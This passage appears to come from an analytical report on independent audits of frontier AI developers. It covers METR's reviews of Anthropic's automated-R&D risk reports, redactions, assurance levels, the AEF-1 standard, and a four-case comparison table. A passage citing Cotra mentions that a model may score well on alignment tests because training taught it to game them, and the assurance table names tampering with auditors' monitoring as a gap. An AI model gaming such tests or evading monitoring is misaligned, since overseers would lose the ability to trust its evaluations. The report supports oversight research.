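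A company's statement that it made no redactions can be true and still mislead, because information that never entered a document doesn't count as redacted. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But the report's argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

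A company can also let an auditor publish its main finding while redacting most of the best evidence for it, as Anthropic did with METR in November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration in AI development. The redactions therefore affected the findings as well as the evidence for them.

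METR did better on this test in November than it would have in earlier years. It told readers something Anthropic had not said publicly, but it gave them little new evidence to examine, so they mostly had to trust METR.

### Can anyone check the auditor?

In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer matters in a small survey, and this is the kind of mistake that the person who wrote the summary is least likely to notice, though auditors make such mistakes too.

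In a real check, a second group would get the same material and reach its own conclusion before reading the first group's. For the November investigation, this would mean giving METR's full report, and the data behind it, to qualified people bound by the same confidentiality terms. Anthropic could do that without showing anything to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

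Several evaluators at one company check each other only if their questions overlap. OpenAI's four embedded groups mostly have different jobs, so if Apollo Research misjudges what training rewarded, Transluce's work on alignment tests may not reveal it. A company could also bring in a second group for appearance's sake, by giving it only the first group's summary or by choosing one that it expects to agree.

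### What changed because of the audit?

A company can easily say it made changes, but it is hard to show that an audit caused them. The best evidence is dated versions from before and after the change, an explanation of why they differ, and later confirmation by an outsider that the change works.

METR's May review provides some of this evidence. METR published its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, and recommended that readers use the original. Successful corrections before publication tend to hide the evidence that they were needed, so readers would have known less about what was wrong with Anthropic's original report if METR had published only the updated review.

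The review seems to have changed Anthropic's argument but not its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Correcting an argument is a modest form of leverage. Repairing a safeguard is more valuable. Delaying a release is stronger evidence that the company took the finding seriously, because it usually costs the company more.

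A change the company had already planned may look like a response to an audit. After METR's November findings, Anthropic promised its own analysis and new steps on safety and security. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish presented those steps as a response to AI's rapid improvement. If Anthropic takes them, outsiders will still have to work out which ones METR influenced.

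A company can also make its adoption rate look good by accepting mostly minor changes. It might accept nine recommendations about wording, reject the one that would delay its product, and announce that it adopted 90% of the auditor's advice. Better evidence would be that an audit led the company to do something that hurt its business, such as delaying a product.

An audit may change nothing because the company's claim is true and its safeguards are sound, so a single audit with no effect isn't a failure. A long run of such audits is more suspicious. In the invented example, a strong audit produces an adverse report 20% of the time, so ten strong audits in a row would produce none only about 11% of the time. Ten weak audits would produce none about 35% of the time. Ten audits without an adverse report are some evidence that the audits are weak, although they could also mean that the company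 is unusually careful.

### Who decided the consequence, and when?

A company that decides what a bad finding means only after seeing it can usually argue that the finding means little. A proper commitment therefore states in advance what would trigger a consequence, who judges whether that has happened, what the consequence is, and when it must happen. The Illinois fines come close to this, although the attorney general still has to decide to seek them.

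Buyers and insurers, not only regulators, can impose consequences after an adverse audit report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and they expect insurers to rely on audits too. If an insurer had agreed in writing to withdraw cover after an adverse report, the auditor would have considerable leverage without any new law. Brundage and colleagues also propose "live" certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If those conditions change materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change.

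Company safety policies often seem to fix in advance what the company must do if its AI reaches a certain point. Anthropic, for example, wrote down which precautions it should have in place once AI dramatically accelerates its research. But Anthropic also judges whether it has reached that point. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but this finding did not by itself oblige Anthropic to do anything.

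A company could meet this test on paper by attaching a severe penalty to a finding that no auditor could make. For example, it might promise to cancel a release if an auditor proves that the model will cause a catastrophe. It could also keep the right to rewrite the policy before the next audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

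| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; chains of thought; removable filters; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilful prompting; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
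| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
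| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independently selected teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can, such as a government checking a rival country's compliance with a treaty.

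Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of December 2025 at AAL-1. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that, with investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Frontier companies could easily afford this, so money is probably not the main reason they lack better audits.

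METR's November investigation is hard to place on this scale. It resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length, staff interviews and use of internal records. But it covered one question about the company, and METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models.

The levels are defined mainly by what goes into an audit, such as time, documents and kinds of access. Brundage and colleagues describe the errors each level can miss but not how often it misses them. We can't assume any false-clean rate for an AAL-2 audit, such as 20%, until somebody measures it with planted faults.

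### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions on independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations, and evaluators publish a completed checklist with their work. The standard covers the conditions an evaluator worked under, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the conclusion deserves, so an evaluator could meet AEF-1 and still do only limited, AAL-1 work.

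AEF-1 and the framework from Brundage and colleagues both cover independence. AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, so an evaluator that holds shares in the company must say so but may still do the work. Brundage and colleagues' requirements become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-2 they include a cooling-off period between jobs, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Anthropic is stricter than AEF-1 on shares and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

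Neither AAL nor AEF-1 measures leverage. An AAL-4 auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had ignored its own safety framework, and the company could still release the model the next day. The same could happen after an evaluation that fully met AEF-1. Live certification would add a small automatic consequence, but mainly in response to changes in the company's systems. Both schemes still help because they make findings more reliable, and leverage based on unreliable findings would be dangerous. A government shouldn't be able to stop a release because of a test that the evaluator had only three days to run.

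### Four cases

In the table, "not known" means only that the answer is not established, so it should not be read as "no".

| Test | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 | METR's review of Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI's first embedded phase, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the auditor have found the fault? | Not known; no fine-tuning and no final version | Not known; relied partly on OpenAI's written answers | Miss rate not known, but METR did find a real understatement | Not known |
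| Did it choose its own questions? | Partly: its own tests, on versions OpenAI supplied | Largely, within three weeks of testing | Partly: wide scope, with sensitive topics excluded | Partly: scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Can it publish bad news and say what is missing? | Not by right, though OpenAI reported some of the results | Only with OpenAI's approval | Main conclusions, yes; most of the best evidence, no | Varies: Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
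| Can a second party check the work? | Hardly: the public never had the early versions | Partly: anyone can test the released model, but not OpenAI's answers | Partly: scores of public models, but not the redacted evidence | Not known; OpenAI's board committee sees Transluce's full findings but is not an outsider |
| Did anything change? | Not known | Not known | Anthropic promised an analysis and new safety steps; delivery not known | Too early to say |
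| Was the consequence fixed? | No: OpenAI was not formally expected to use the findings | Not known | Partly: precautions exist, but Anthropic judges when they apply | Not known |

Auditors' right to publish improved most between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, the group now called METR had no right of its own to publish its findings about GPT-4, although OpenAI's system card reported some of its results. By 2026, it could publicly contradict Anthropic. Auditors' ability to trigger a consequence has improved much less. Anthropic's threshold comes closest to providing that ability, but even there METR can only offer an opinion.

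Adding up the answers would be a mistake, as the November column shows. METR's investigation got only a partial answer on most of the other tests, but METR could publish its main conclusion, and that conclusion corrected the public record. The investigation therefore had leverage over a claim. For OpenAI's programme, the most useful evidence will come when it first produces a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

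### Can a weak audit do harm?

Jacob Krell, who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that he has seen audits of large systems in which two auditors found real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and that the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

The invented example shows how a hospital could be worse off for reading a weak audit, even if the audit contains some real information. Suppose the hospital will rely on a safety claim only if it is at least 90% sure that the claim is true. Without an audit it is 80% sure, so it keeps its own precautions. After a clean report from a weak audit, it should be 84% sure and still keep them. If it mistakes the weak audit for a strong one, it will be 95% sure and drop them. It would then expect about 45 of 900 clean reports to involve false claims, when 140 would.

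In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says outsiders can play a valuable part, but she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" risks "putting the cart before the horse". She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for testing such claims, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. If she is right, more staff and time won't be enough to turn a weak audit into a strong one. She also argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report, published six weeks later, had to rely on that kind of judgement.

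One argument for accepting weaker audits is that auditors can only develop their methods by trying them on real companies. METR did audits that were weaker than it wanted, and learned from them which documents to ask for, how to assess redactions and how to phrase an adverse conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend early pilots of AAL-3 and AAL-4 to find out how to make such audits feasible. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's later work with Anthropic to have different terms from their own review, and the embedded programme has already given METR deeper access. Krell himself called the six embedded researchers a pilot and said he would rather have them than not.

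But the terms don't always improve. In its summer trial, for example, OpenAI limited the disclosure of redactions. A company might also be willing to run pilots indefinitely, because each one earns it some credit without committing it to anything.

An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give investors, officials and business customers the same clean report, with or without a plain statement of the audit's terms on the first page, such as "the company could redact anything, and the evaluator had ten days". If the statement makes readers appropriately cautious, including one in each report will prevent most of the harm. If readers trust both versions equally, the objection to publishing weak but favourable reviews is much stronger, and evaluators should think harder about whether to publish them at all.

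The remaining question is whether pilots lead to better audits. We could follow one company through several engagements and see whether the auditor gets more freedom, finds more of the planted faults, and brings about changes that require the company to give something up. If the third pilot has the same terms as the first, and the company still cites it as support for its safety claims, then the critics are right about that company.

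Until such evidence exists, the pilots seem worth continuing, mainly because METR has been frank about their limits and has used them to publish findings that Anthropic didn't volunteer. The greater danger of false assurance comes from companies' summaries of the work. A company that says outside testing was "consistent with" its conclusion should also have to say whether the testers examined that conclusion, and what they would have been allowed to publish if they had disagreed.
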